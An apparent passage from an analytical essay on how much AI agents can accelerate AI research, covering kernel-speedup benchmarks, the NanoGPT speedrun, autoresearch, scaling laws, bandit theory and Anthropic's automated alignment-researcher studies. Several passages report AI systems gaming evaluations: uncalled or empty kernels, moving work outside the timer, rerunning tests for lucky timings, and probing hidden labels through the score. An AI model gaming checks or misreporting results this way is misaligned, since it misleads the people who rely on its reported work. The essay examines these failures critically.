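Anthropic tests each new Claude model by asking it to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3x in May 2025. The system card published with Claude Mythos Preview reports 16.5x for Opus 4.5, 34x for Opus 4.6 and 52x for Mythos Preview in April 2026. Anthropic estimates that a skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4x.

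Anthropic warns against treating the 52x as a real-world training speedup, because the gain depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code was. If the rewritten code does the same calculation on the same machine, a 52-fold gain means the original used less than 2% of the machine's capacity. Code that inefficient is useful for a test, but a company that spends billions on chips has already removed most of the waste from its own code.

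The comparison between models is more informative, since they all started from the same code. Within a year, Claude went from roughly matching what a skilled person does in a few hours to far exceeding it. Anthropic doesn't estimate what a person could reach on this task in a week, but for a separate kernel task in the same system card, it equates a 300x speedup with 40 hours of human work. Mythos Preview's best result on that task was 399x. Results there also depend on the software around the model. Opus 4.6 reached 190x with the standard setup and 427x with an experimental one.

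So Claude can do this kind of work quickly once someone has defined the goal and the checks. How much computing time this saves a company depends on the state of its code.

### Speedups that came from flawed tests

Some reported speedups were not real. In February 2025, the Japanese startup Sakana AI announced an "AI CUDA Engineer" that wrote kernels for Nvidia chips. It claimed speedups of 10 to 100 times over plain code in PyTorch, a widely used framework for building AI models, according to the *Hackster.io* article *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*. Soon afterwards, one user measured a threefold slowdown, and Lucas Beyer of OpenAI traced the error to a subtle bug in the code, according to *Sakana walks back claims that its AI can dramatically speed up model training*, a TechCrunch report that Kowatek reposted. Sakana AI then found that its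 system had exploited weaknesses in the test program. It apologised, closed many of the loopholes and began revising its results.

The final figures were much smaller. *LLM4LLM* (2026) compares kernel-writing systems and gives the AI CUDA Engineer an average speedup of 1.36x on an Nvidia H100 chip, still measured against plain PyTorch, which runs operations one at a time with little optimisation. Averages can also mislead. KernelBlaster, another system in the comparison, has an arithmetic mean of 10.2x but a geometric mean of 2.6x, because a few enormous speedups pull up the arithmetic mean.

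Models could easily pass the tests without doing the task. Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1*, a revision of the most common kernel benchmark, lists several ways they had done so. Some wrote a kernel and never called it. Others wrote one that did nothing, and passed because the test read the kernel's output from memory that still held the correct result. The lab tightened its tests and added guidance on checking whether a claimed speedup is physically plausible.

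That didn't end the problem. In *Case Study* (2026) by Wafer, a company that works on AI-written kernels, an agent's kernel appeared to run 104 times faster than PyTorch while reading meaningless data from memory. It passed the checks until Wafer added one for whether results stayed the same from run to run. Shetty and Jain (2025) found that on GSO, their benchmark for making software faster, an average of 30% of a model's solutions were attempts to cheat. Across all attempts at a solution, 18% cheated and still passed the correctness tests, though many of these failed GSO's further requirement of a large speedup. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* uses a different safeguard, scoring the code on realistic tasks that the agent can't see.

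Anthropic had similar trouble with Mythos Preview. In the training-code test, the model moved the computation into a function outside the timed part, so the timer measured only a lookup. Anthropic excluded such attempts from the 52x figure and had people check the highest scores. In another case, the model ran about 160 further tests of identical code to get a lucky measurement. It noted a stable median of about 7.58 microseconds but recorded 7.473 as a new best. This 1.4% difference is larger than the whole saving in Gemini's training time, so anyone claiming gains of this size needs to repeat the measurements and report typical results.

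Newer benchmarks test kernels inside complete models. *FastKernels* (2026) compares AI-written kernels with those that production software already uses. Five agents achieved speedups of 1.6x to 6.6x on individual kernels, but at most 1.25x on whole models. Only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. *Are LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Production-Ready?* (2026) takes its 30 operations from about 20 models in commercial use. The best of six agents reached 10.7% of the hardware limit, and none matched the kernel already in production.

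These results are hard to reconcile with Meta's 60% unless the starting conditions explain the difference. The commercial benchmark is designed to hide where its problems come from, so that agents can't just reproduce known kernels. AlphaEvolve changed only part of a rule that experts had already tuned. Companies are also more likely to publish their successes than the kernels on which the search found nothing.

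### How much compute this can free

Each improvement to a kernel leaves less room for the next. If a laboratory's training code uses 40% of its chips' peak arithmetic rate, perfect code for the same calculation would be 2.5 times as fast. At 60%, the maximum speedup is 1.7x, and at 80% it is only 1.25x. Some real kernels are already in this range. In a post for PyTorch, Meta's engineers describe an attention kernel that runs 621 trillion operations per second on an H100. Nvidia rates that chip at about 989 trillion for this kind of arithmetic, which leaves room for at most another 1.6x speedup.

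These limits are low compared with the growth in hardware. At the three- to fourfold yearly growth in experiment compute that Epoch AI found, a 1% saving equals about three days of growth, and Meta's 25% equals about two months. Going from 40% of the peak rate to 100%, which nobody achieves in practice, would equal only eight to ten months.

Some of the work recurs, because a kernel tuned for one chip performs poorly on the next. Meta plans four generations of its own chips within two years, and new model designs also bring operations that have no fast kernel yet. Agents can shorten the time that new hardware runs inefficiently. Suppose engineers would need six months to bring a new chip steadily from 30% of its peak rate to 40%, and an agent gets it there almost at once. The laboratory gains about 14% more computation during those six months, but only 3% over a two-year life of the chip.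 The agent can avoid a similar loss with each new generation, but this doesn't raise the limit.

The search also uses compute. If it takes 1,000 chip-hours and reduces the compute needed for later runs by 10%, it breaks even only after runs that would otherwise have used 10,000 chip-hours. A kernel that a whole laboratory uses every day easily passes that threshold, but a kernel for one small experiment usually won't. For an unusual idea, a quick AI-written kernel may help mainly by making it possible to test an idea that wouldn't have justified weeks of an expert's time.

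Engineers can avoid the hardware limit by reducing the calculation itself. Meta's attention kernel became 2.4 times as fast partly because the engineers removed redundant copies of user data. Such reductions are hard to find for basic operations. AlphaEvolve discovered a way to multiply two 4 × 4 grids of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. For 56 years, the best general method had needed 49, so the reduction is 2%. Novikov and colleagues present it as a mathematical result, not as a faster way to train models. Researchers can save far more computation by running a smaller experiment, if its result still holds in a large model.

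## Small experiments in place of large ones: the NanoGPT speedrun and autoresearch

The compute needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters (its adjustable numbers) times the amount of text it is trained on. A model with a tenth of the parameters, trained on a tenth of the text, therefore needs about 1% of the compute. With the compute for one full-size run, a laboratory could train 100 models of that size, or 10,000 that use 0.01% each. Small runs also usually finish sooner, so a series of experiments in which each depends on the last takes less time.

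An idea eventually has to work in the large model, so researchers usually test it at several sizes. With the compute of one full-size run, a laboratory could test 2,500 ideas at 0.01% of that compute each, the best 25 again at 1%, and the best five at 10%. But an idea that looks useless at the smallest size is never tested again, so this works only if results from the smallest runs predict those from the largest well.

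### The NanoGPT speedrun

The NanoGPT speedrun is a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The model has to reach a loss of 3.28 on web text it hasn't seen. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word), and a loss of 3.28 means the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 4%. Contestants start from the 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and may change the model's design, the training method and the kernels.

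The first version, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, took 45 minutes. Contestants had cut this to 3 minutes by January 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and later that year to 2 minutes 20 seconds. By March 2026, after 77 records by 36 contributors, the run took about 1 minute 26 seconds, 31 times faster than the first version.

METR (2026) sorted these records by where their ideas came from. Ideas taken directly from papers or software libraries made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work another 3.0 times, and ideas invented in the contest 1.6 times. Most of the speedup therefore came from research done elsewhere. The developers of two much larger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, did adopt one of the contest's inventions, Muon, a method of adjusting a model's parameters that first appeared in the third record.

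Four of the 77 records credit both an AI agent and a person. METR rated the ideas in these records as shallow to moderate, though one agent noticed that the code had been ignoring a setting for months. METR doesn't conclude that agents have shallower ideas than people, because recent human records look much the same. It also doesn't know how many attempts failed or how much the people steered the agents.

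In July, METR reported its own runs, in which agents worked alone for up to five days with 32 H100s and a budget of up to $10,000 each. They started from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Claude Opus 4.8 found improvements of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 about 1%. Two older models appeared to make progress, but it disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. METR estimates very roughly that people need 16 hours of work, worth about $2,500, for each 1% improvement. Above about $3,300, a person would achieve more than Opus 4.8 for the same money.

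Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most agent runs. Two of the most successful human contributors had each spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing for all their records, and one of them told METR, "The bottleneck was ideas, not compute." Using small models can therefore largely remove the compute bottleneck, but the speed of research then depends on good ideas. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants, most of them new combinations of a few settings. The contest's maintainer would have accepted roughly 70% of the ideas from the two better agents, but described these ideas as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and less useful for other models.

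Newer agents do better on a related task. The AI company Prime Intellect runs a version of the speedrun that counts training steps instead of time, with a baseline of 3,290 steps and a human record of 2,600. Anthropic's Fable 5 got down to 2,726 steps in about nine days, closing 82% of the gap between the baseline and the human record. Opus 4.8 closed 39%. Because people had already reached that record, the agents may have seen some of the solutions in their training data. METR found this problem when it started agents from an old speedrun record.

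### Autoresearch

In March 2026, Karpathy released autoresearch, a small program that lets an agent run experiments unattended. A person writes the instructions in a text file. The agent then edits a training script of about 630 lines, trains a model for exactly five minutes and measures its loss on held-out text. If the loss falls, the agent keeps the change and builds on it; otherwise it goes back to the previous version. That allows twelve experiments an hour, or about a hundred overnight, according to adlrocha's *Auto-research*. *Karpathy Just Turned One GPU Into a Research Lab*, from Garry's List, describes an early run in which the agent kept 15 changes out of 83 experiments.

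Karpathy also used the system on nanochat, his project for training a small chatbot cheaply. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. It found them on a 12-layer model, and Karpathy then applied them to a 24-layer one. According to *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (gu-log, 2026), the time needed to match the full-size GPT-2 fell 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

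The improvements therefore held on a larger model, and testing them on the small one saved a lot of time. A 12-layer run takes about five minutes, according to a nanochat guide on Mintlify. At two hours each, 700 runs of the larger model would have taken 58 days on one machine. But a 24-layer nanochat model is still tiny, as the guide's first 24-layer run used 4.3 × 10¹⁹ arithmetic operations, about 300 times fewer than a typical notable model of 2023.

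In a second round, the agent cut the time to 1.65 hours. Karpathy said on Hacker News that he had told it to look for ideas in the NanoGPT speedrun, and that it had added some new parts to the model's design as well as adjusting settings. Other commenters thought that older automatic tuning methods could have found most of the agent's changes faster. Karpathy answered that those methods can't rewrite code freely or learn from one experiment to the next. The dispute matters little for compute, because most of the saving comes from using a small model. The agent saves researchers the work of writing and checking hundreds of variants.

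### When a small test gives the wrong answer

In one 10.5-hour autoresearch session, adlrocha reports, halving the batch size (the amount of text a model processes before each parameter update) produced the largest single gain. Smaller batches fit more updates into each five-minute run. But a larger nanochat model benefited from a bigger batch. Karpathy had chosen about 500,000 tokens by testing a 12-layer model, and doubling that cut training time by 5% with 26 layers. The autoresearch and nanochat setups differ in more than model size, so the comparison is imperfect, but it shows why copying a setting from a small run can be a mistake. Karpathy replaced the fixed batch size with a rule that adjusts it to the model's depth. Nanochat's leaderboard also accepts only changes that work at different depths.

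Short runs create a similar problem. A participant in the Hacker News discussion pointed out that a method can learn quickly for five minutes and then stop improving. Another suggested predicting the rest of each run from its first few minutes, and occasionally giving rejected ideas a longer run. This catches some of the errors but uses some of the compute that short runs save.

### Predicting large runs from small ones

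Researchers can avoid relying on a single small test by training a method at several sizes and extending the trend. They commonly use a scaling law of the form

L(C) = E + aC^(−b)

where L is the loss, C is the training compute and E is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute. The constants a and b depend on the method. If researchers subtract E and plot the results on logarithmic axes, the points fall close to a straight line with slope −b, which they can extend to larger runs.

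To compare an old method with a new one, they ask how many times less compute the new one needs for the same loss. If the new method has constants a′ and b′, setting the two losses equal gives

f(C) = (a/a′)^(1/b′) × C^(1 − b/b′)

where C is the compute that the old method needs. If both lines have the same slope (b = b′), the second factor is 1 and the saving is the same at every size. A small test then gives the right answer. If the new method has a steeper line, the saving grows with compute.

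If b is 0.08 and b′ is 0.10, the saving grows about 1.6-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. If the methods are equally good at 10¹⁶ operations, the new one needs 16 times less compute at 10²² operations, but a researcher who tested only at 10¹⁶ would see no benefit. Small errors in the slope also matter, since the saving at 10²² is less than fivefold if b′ is really 0.09.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, estimated how much of past progress depended on scale. They trained models of 1.6 million to 29 million parameters, comparing Transformers, the design behind today's language models, with LSTMs, the design they replaced. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easier loss target and 29 times less for a harder one, so their advantage grew with scale. Removing several improvements made to Transformers since 2017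 barely changed how quickly loss fell as compute increased. Most of the individual changes the researchers tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two.

Extending these trends to 2023 compute levels, they estimate that algorithms became 3,360 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. The move to Transformers contributed a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training text contributed a factor of 3.7. Together, these account for 88% of the gain on a logarithmic scale. At 10¹⁶ operations, the total gain might be only about 20-fold.

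The change in balance corrected an earlier extrapolation error. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues concluded from small runs that developers should spend extra compute mostly on larger models. Two years later, Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow equally. The two recipes give similar results at the sizes Kaplan's team tested but diverge for larger models. Later researchers blamed the error partly on the size of the runs and partly on a miscount of parameters and a poor training schedule. More careful work could have caught the last two without a larger experiment.

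These results are fairly encouraging for using autoresearch to find small improvements, since savings that don't depend on scale should carry over to large models. But in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments, these improvements add up to less than a factor of ten. A lab looking for larger gains has to recognize methods that improve with scale, some of which may look worse than the old method in a small test.

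With hindsight, the trend for Transformers was visible even in tiny models. This suggests that a careful series of small runs can find scale-dependent improvements, at least when the difference is this large. But the estimate of 3,360 is an extrapolation from models with fewer than 30 million parameters. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the figure could be sensitive to the measured slope, and that LSTMs might have done better with more tuning. Their experiments also leave out improvements in training data and innovations since 2023.

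### Do only near-frontier experiments count?

Tom Davidson argues in a note for Forethought that better algorithms alone ease the compute limit. If algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. A sceptic can answer that only near-frontier experiments matter, such as those that each use 1% of the laboratory's compute. The laboratory can run only 100 of these at a time, however efficient its algorithms become.

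Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from runs that use ever smaller fractions of the compute, which the evidence on Transformers and Muon partly supports. He also argues that history contradicts the sceptic's claim. Over the past ten years, he writes, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell significantly. If these experiments were the bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed.

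Davidson gives no figures for the fall. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute used for notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, while Epoch AI put the growth in experiment compute at 3- to 4-fold. The number of near-frontier experiments changes each year by the ratio of these rates, so a small difference in the estimates makes a large difference to the result over ten years. The table also applies Forethought's formula to each case, with ρ = −0.4, equal weights and a thousandfold increase in labour. That increase is the lower figure from the discussion of Davidson's note.

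| Yearly growth in experiment compute | Near-frontier experiments after ten years, compared with the start | Pace of progress if labour can partly replace them |
|---|---|---|
| 3x | 4% | 0.24x |
| 3.5x | 21% | 1.1x |
| 4x | 78% | 3.8x |

If labour can't replace near-frontier experiments at all, as Whitfill and Wu's second model suggested, progress should have slowed in proportion to the middle column. Past estimates of algorithmic progress average 2- to 3-fold a year and don't suggest a slowdown of 80% or more. Davidson's reply is therefore strong against this assumption if the number of experiments fell that far. At 4-fold growth the number hardly fell, so the history provides little evidence either way. The true fall may have been greater than the table shows, because the largest training runs grew faster than those of notable models in general.

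His reply is weaker if labour can partly replace these experiments. In the middle row, a thousandfold increase in labour keeps progress at its original pace despite the loss of four fifths of the near-frontier experiments. The extra spending on researchers could then explain why progress didn't slow. But if new ideas also became harder to find, as in many other fields, keeping the pace steady would have taken even more effort, which makes this explanation less plausible.

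Larger training runs could also explain some of the progress. If an algorithm saves more compute in larger models, measured efficiency rises whenever developers increase the size of their runs, even if nobody has a new idea. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that growing compute may explain most of the past gains, and Cunningham and colleagues write that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute. In a software intelligence explosion, hardware stays fixed, so this source of progress would largely disappear. The ten years of history Davidson uses therefore can't show that progress would continue at the same rate. But the largest run would also stop growing, so researchers could keep learning about one size instead of predicting how methods behave at the next.

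The NanoGPT speedrun is closer to this situation, because its hardware never changed. Contestants made training 31 times faster on the same chips, but only a factor of 1.6 came from ideas invented in the contest. The rest drew on outside research, some of it from organisations whose compute was growing. A laboratory can't count on that outside research if everyone's hardware is fixed. But METR estimates that contestants put only about 1,650 hours of work into the records up to April 2026, less than one person's full-time year, so the contest can't show how much further thousands of agents would get on the same chips.

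## Parallel agents in place of successive experiments: Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

Thousands of agents can test thousands of ideas at once if they have enough chips, but not when each experiment needs the result of the one before. With a serial depth of D (the length of the longest such chain) and a latency of L for each experiment, a project takes at least

T ≥ D × L

however many agents work on it. Ten three-day experiments that depend on one another take 30 days.

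The supply of chips sets a separate minimum. If a project needs N experiments and the laboratory can run m at once, the project takes at least N × L / m. Buying chips lowers this minimum but doesn't change D × L. To get below D × L, researchers need quicker experiments or a shorter chain. They can often shorten the chain by running tests that may turn out to be unnecessary.

### Trading extra tests for time

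Suppose a setting has 1,000 possible values in order, one of which is best, and testing a value shows whether the best one is higher. A researcher who tests one value at a time can halve the range with each test, so she needs 10 rounds and 10 tests. If she runs k evenly spaced tests at once, they split the range into k + 1 parts, and R rounds are enough when

(k + 1)^R ≥ 1,000

Running nine tests at a time narrows the range from 1,000 values to 100, then to 10, then to one. The table uses the assumption from an earlier example that each test occupies 64 chips for three days.

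| Tests at a time | Rounds | Total tests | Days | Chips needed at once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 30 | 64 |
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 15 | 192 |
| 9 | 3 | 27 | 9 | 576 |
| 31 | 2 | 62 | 6 | 1,984 |
| 999 | 1 | 999 | 3 | 63,936 |

Going from one test at a time to nine makes the search 3.3 times faster and uses 2.7 times as much compute. Going from nine to 999 makes it only another 3 times faster and uses 37 times as much compute as running nine. Parallel testing shortens the wait for results but makes any shortage of chips worse. If the laboratory had only 64 chips, the 27 tests would have to queue, and the search would take 81 days instead of 30.

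Running three tests at a time amounts to running the middle test together with both of its possible follow-ups. One follow-up always turns out to be useless, but the researcher saves a round.

### How few rounds can be enough

Real experiments are noisy, so researchers often have to repeat them. Mathematicians study this problem with the multi-armed bandit, a model named after slot machines. A player faces K machines, called arms, whose average payouts are unknown, and each pull of an arm gives one noisy sample. In the batched version, the player has to commit to a batch of pulls before seeing any of the results. Doctors face the same restriction when they treat a group of patients at once and then design the next trial.

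Gao, Han and colleagues (2019), in *Batched Multi-armed Bandits Problem*, worked out how much the player loses by using few batches. They measured regret, the total payout lost compared with always pulling the best arm. With T pulls in M batches, the best achievable regret in the worst case grows roughly as

√K × T^(1/(2 − 2^(1−M)))

if one ignores logarithmic factors. For a million pulls, the part that depends on T is 1,000,000 with one batch, 10,000 with two, about 2,700 with three and about 1,600 with four. A player who sees every result before the next pull gets 1,000. Four batches therefore achieve most of what a million successive decisions would. The method is simple: pull all the remaining arms equally often, drop the ones that are clearly worse, and repeat.

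A good player should lose less when the differences between arms are large. Meeting that stricter standard takes more batches, roughly log T. *Batched bandit problems* (2015) concludes that batching is a real constraint only when the number of batches is much smaller than log T, as it often is in clinical practice.

Researchers mostly want to find the best option and don't mind if some tests along the way give poor results. *Optimal Batched Best Arm Identification* (2023) gives a method for this that needs only three batches of tests on average. As the permitted chance of error approaches zero, the method needs no more tests in total than the best sequential method.

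Teams of agents also need to share results. Hillel, Koren and colleagues (2013), in *Distributed Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits*, showed that k players who communicate only once, at the end, learn about √k times faster than one player, and that in general they can't do better. Tao, Zhang and Zhou (2019), in *Collaborative Learning with Limited Interaction*, extended this to K agents who work in R rounds and share their results between rounds. The speedup is about K^((R−1)/R), again ignoring logarithmic factors. With two rounds, a thousand agents would be about 32 times faster than one agent. With three rounds they would be about 100 times faster, and with five about 250 times. A nearly full speedup takes about ln K rounds, or seven for a thousand agents.

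All these results assume that the list of arms is complete at the start. A few rounds are enough if a laboratory knows its options and only needs to measure them more precisely. But an experiment often suggests an idea that wasn't on anyone's list, and bandit theory gives no upper bound on how many rounds it takes to reach such ideas.

### Anthropic's weak-to-strong study

In April 2026, Anthropic tested parallel agents on a problem from alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as people intend. The problem, weak-to-strong supervision, stands in for people supervising models more capable than themselves. A weak model labels training examples for a stronger one, and the researcher tries to get the strong model to perform as well as if it had learned from correct labels. The score is the share of the performance gap recovered:

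PGR = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

Here "student" is the strong model's performance after learning from the weak model, "teacher" is the weak model's performance, and "ceiling" is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels.

Wen, Qiu and colleagues report the study in full in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods for judging which of two chatbot answers is better, and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then recovered 97% within five days. They worked for 800 cumulative hours and cost about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

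The comparison favours the agents because they could invent new methods, while the two researchers tuned existing ones. If the researchers worked eight-hour days, they also had 112 hours between them, a seventh of the agents' time. Even so, the agents far outperformed the researchers, and at low cost.

Each agent worked in its own sandbox (an isolated computing environment), posted findings to a shared forum and uploaded its code for the others to use. Sharing worked best when every finding was available inside each agent's sandbox. Agents that had to search a remote database by keyword missed findings that their search terms didn't cover.

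Each agent also started from a different, deliberately vague direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions, and made much less progress. They still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two human researchers, according to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026). Agents given a detailed, fixed workflow also did worse, because they rushed into full training runs when a small preliminary test would have shown that the idea was wrong.

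Each training run also took less than two hours. The agents averaged 89 hours each, enough for about 44 two-hour runs in succession, so the study allowed many successive experiments as well as parallel ones. If every run had taken two days, 44 successive runs would have taken almost three months. Wen and colleagues compare nine agents with assigned directions to nine without, rather than nine agents to one, so the study can't show how much of the progress came from working in parallel.

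### Human-made scores and the production test

People chose the models and data, wrote the scoring rule and kept the correct labels away from the agents, but the agents still found ways to cheat. On mathematics problems, one found that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Some uncovered correct labels by changing their prediction for a single example and checking whether the score rose. The researchers hadn't predicted any of these tricks. Anthropic disqualified the entries it caught. Wen and colleagues conclude that the main bottleneck in alignment research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations.

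Agents could submit as many solutions as they liked and used the test score to guide their search, so the 97% is probably somewhat inflated. Tests on other tasks are more informative. The best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, where it was about double the human baseline. Another leading method recovered 75% in mathematics but worsened performance in coding.

Anthropic then tried one method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system. The method improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes this as the agents' most effective method, but according to the full write-up it had recovered 78% of the gap, well short of the best method's 97%. The failure therefore doesn't show that the best method wouldn't work at production scale.

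Wen and colleagues think the method failed on production data because the strong model's preferences, which the method uses to correct the teacher's labels, were too weak to help. They suspect that their way of eliciting these preferences was too simple. They also warn that agents tend to exploit peculiarities of the models and data they work with, so a laboratory would have to use some of the time it saved to check results at a larger scale.

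### Ten alignment failures

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (August 2026) gave teams of five agents a wider range of problems. The agents, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had to correct ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each attempt, an agent trained a model for about 30 minutes on one GPU and received a score from public benchmarks. Teams could continue for up to 48 hours.

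The agents found methods that reduced all ten failures. The improvements held on benchmarks they hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger, which is better evidence of transfer than the April study had.

The agents also beat proposals from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which the researchers had ideas, after 6.4 hours on average. Anthropic reports that the agents' best method on deception did 20% better than the best human proposal. But the researchers had up to eight hours to write down an idea and no chance to test and revise it, while the agents had dozens of rounds to do so. The comparison therefore shows more about the value of feedback than about who has better ideas. Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct contest either.

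Sharing results seemed to help here too. A team working on sycophancy closed 23.3% of the gap to a perfect score with the forum and 17.1% without it. This fits the bandit results, but each figure comes from a single run.

However, giving the agents different starting directions had no effect, even though it had helped a lot in April. The agents' ideas were often very similar, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy used the same published technique, yet their scores kept rising. Variety may matter less when the research literature already contains a good approach, as it does for these failures, but neither study tests that explanation.

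Trying many methods also makes the winner look better than it is. Each reported best score came from roughly 150 attempts. If all 150 were equally good and the measurement errors followed a bell curve, the highest score would be about 2.6 standard errors too high on average. Chen and colleagues flagged 39 of the study's 1,601 methods as cheating, and in 26 of those, agents resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. A laboratory can correct for the inflated score by testing the winner again on fresh data, but this adds another round.

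In a separate test, Claude Sonnet 5 tried over 50 sets of training data on an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. Its best solution closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on an automated audit, while the released model closed 72%. The agent worked directly on the large model, so it did not have to transfer a method from a small one. But it was optimising for the same audit that produced the score, and that audit covers only the ten failures.

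Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only when a model works on a task for days. A team can't try 150 solutions in a weekend if each one needs a long run to evaluate. They suggest training models to predict which experiments will succeed, to reduce the number of such runs.

### The penalty for duplicated effort

Growth economists account for researchers making one another less productive, for example by making the same discovery twice. They usually assume that N researchers working in parallel contribute as much as N^λ researchers would without overlap. This is the same λ as in Whitfill and Wu's model of progress. At λ = 1 there is no duplication, and at lower values each additional researcher contributes less.

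| Researchers | Effective number at λ = 0.7 | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 25 | 10 | 4.0 |
| 1,000 | 126 | 32 | 7.9 |

The bandit results suggest that λ depends partly on how often people share their findings. Sharing once gives an exponent of 0.5, and working in four rounds gives 0.75. λ could therefore be higher for AI agents, which can read all of each other's findings within minutes. But copies of the same model tend to have the same ideas, as the April agents did when nobody gave them different directions. Nobody has measured λ for large groups of agents.

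Faster thinking avoids this penalty. One researcher who thinks 50 times faster can learn from each result before starting on the next idea, while 50 researchers working at normal speed may spend much of their time on the same ideas.

### The slow-corporation argument

A 2025 thought experiment by Greenblatt and Lifland, in *Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, uses this difference to estimate how much automated researchers would speed up progress. They imagine three companies with the same total amount of computing:

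| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to do research | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | All at today's median | Like a leading AI company's | All world-class |

AutomatedCorp is a hypothetical company whose AI researchers think 50 times faster than people. SlowCorp is the reverse case. Greenblatt and Lifland guess that NormalCorp could match SlowCorp's progress in a tenth of its own time or less. If so, they argue, the step from NormalCorp to AutomatedCorp should also bring at least a tenfold gain, and their best guess is twentyfold. As with the company of slow-thinking aliens, a sceptic has to explain why labour would stop helping at today's level.

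The staff numbers account for duplicated effort. AutomatedCorp has 50 times as many researchers as NormalCorp, which has 5 times as many as SlowCorp. Greenblatt and Lifland assume that λ is 0.7 for the 5-fold increase and 0.3 for the 50-fold increase, so each is worth a factor of about three. Most of the difference between the companies therefore comes from the speed and quality of their researchers.

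Greenblatt and Lifland discuss several reasons why the two steps might not match. A week is an awkwardly short time to start any project, so SlowCorp may look worse than it should. The best researchers may also matter more than typical ones, and SlowCorp loses them while NormalCorp already has some.

A harder objection from the online discussion of the argument is that today's research methods suit today's ratio of researchers to chips. SlowCorp would struggle partly because nobody had developed methods for so few working hours and so many chips, and AutomatedCorp would have no matching advantage. A fairer comparison would use a SlowCorp that had always worked under its constraints, but it is hard to guess how well such a company would do.

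The thought experiment also leaves out latency. Taken literally, 50 years of research time would let AutomatedCorp do a five-year training run on a modest number of chips. In reality it would have to finish that run in a tenth of a year on 50 times as many chips, which is possible only if the work can be split efficiently across them. Greenblatt and Lifland tell readers to ignore the advantage of having extra time for long runs. Their tenfold or twentyfold gain is therefore an estimate of what faster and better researchers could achieve if waiting for experiments weren't the limit.

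### What faster thinking can shorten

Latency matters because a chain of experiments includes the time between runs as well as the runs themselves. If h is the time spent on interpreting a result and preparing the next experiment, the chain takes

T = D × (h + L)

A project of ten successive experiments, each needing three days to run and two days of human work, takes 50 days. If researchers thought 50 times faster, the human work for each experiment would take about an hour, but the project would still take just over 30 days, a speedup of only 1.6x.

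The gain is larger when runs are short. If the five agents in the August study used all 48 hours to produce about 150 methods, each method took an agent 1.6 hours on average, including half an hour of training. Eliminating all the non-training time would make the loop about 3.2 times faster. The actual limit is lower because some of that time goes to scoring the models.

Better thinking can also reduce D. In the search among 1,000 values, a researcher who tries them in order may need 999 tests, while one who halves the range each time needs 10. Without prior knowledge about the answer, even the best thinking can't guarantee finding it in fewer than 10 successive tests, because each test only distinguishes between two possibilities and nine tests can separate at most 512 values. If earlier results or theory narrow the range to 30 values, five tests are enough.

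L is harder to reduce by thinking alone. Agents can make the code faster, stop a hopeless run early or choose a smaller experiment, but some runs have to be long. Forethought names the months it could take to train each new generation of models as one of two major obstacles to a software intelligence explosion. For researchers who think 50 times faster than people, a three-month run would feel like more than twelve years. They could spend that time studying old results and preparing for every likely outcome, but they would still have to wait for the result.

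## Code review: who checks the code that AI writes

A coding mistake can spoil a three-month run as easily as a five-minute one, so companies check changes before adding them to the shared codebase. An automated test runs the code on a chosen input and compares the output with an expected answer. In code review, a second person reads the proposed change (a pull request) and comments on or approves it before the author merges it.

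Tests are good at catching code that used to work and no longer does, and they take almost no effort to rerun. But they cover only the inputs and answers that somebody thought of. A reviewer can notice that the author solved the wrong problem or wrote something nobody will be able to maintain, though reviewers also get tired and skim long changes. Suppose a script is meant to evaluate a model on questions the model has never seen, but loads the training questions by mistake. The script runs without errors and passes a test that checks whether the score is between 0 and 1. A reviewer who knows what the experiment is for may spot the wrong file name.

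### The load on reviewers

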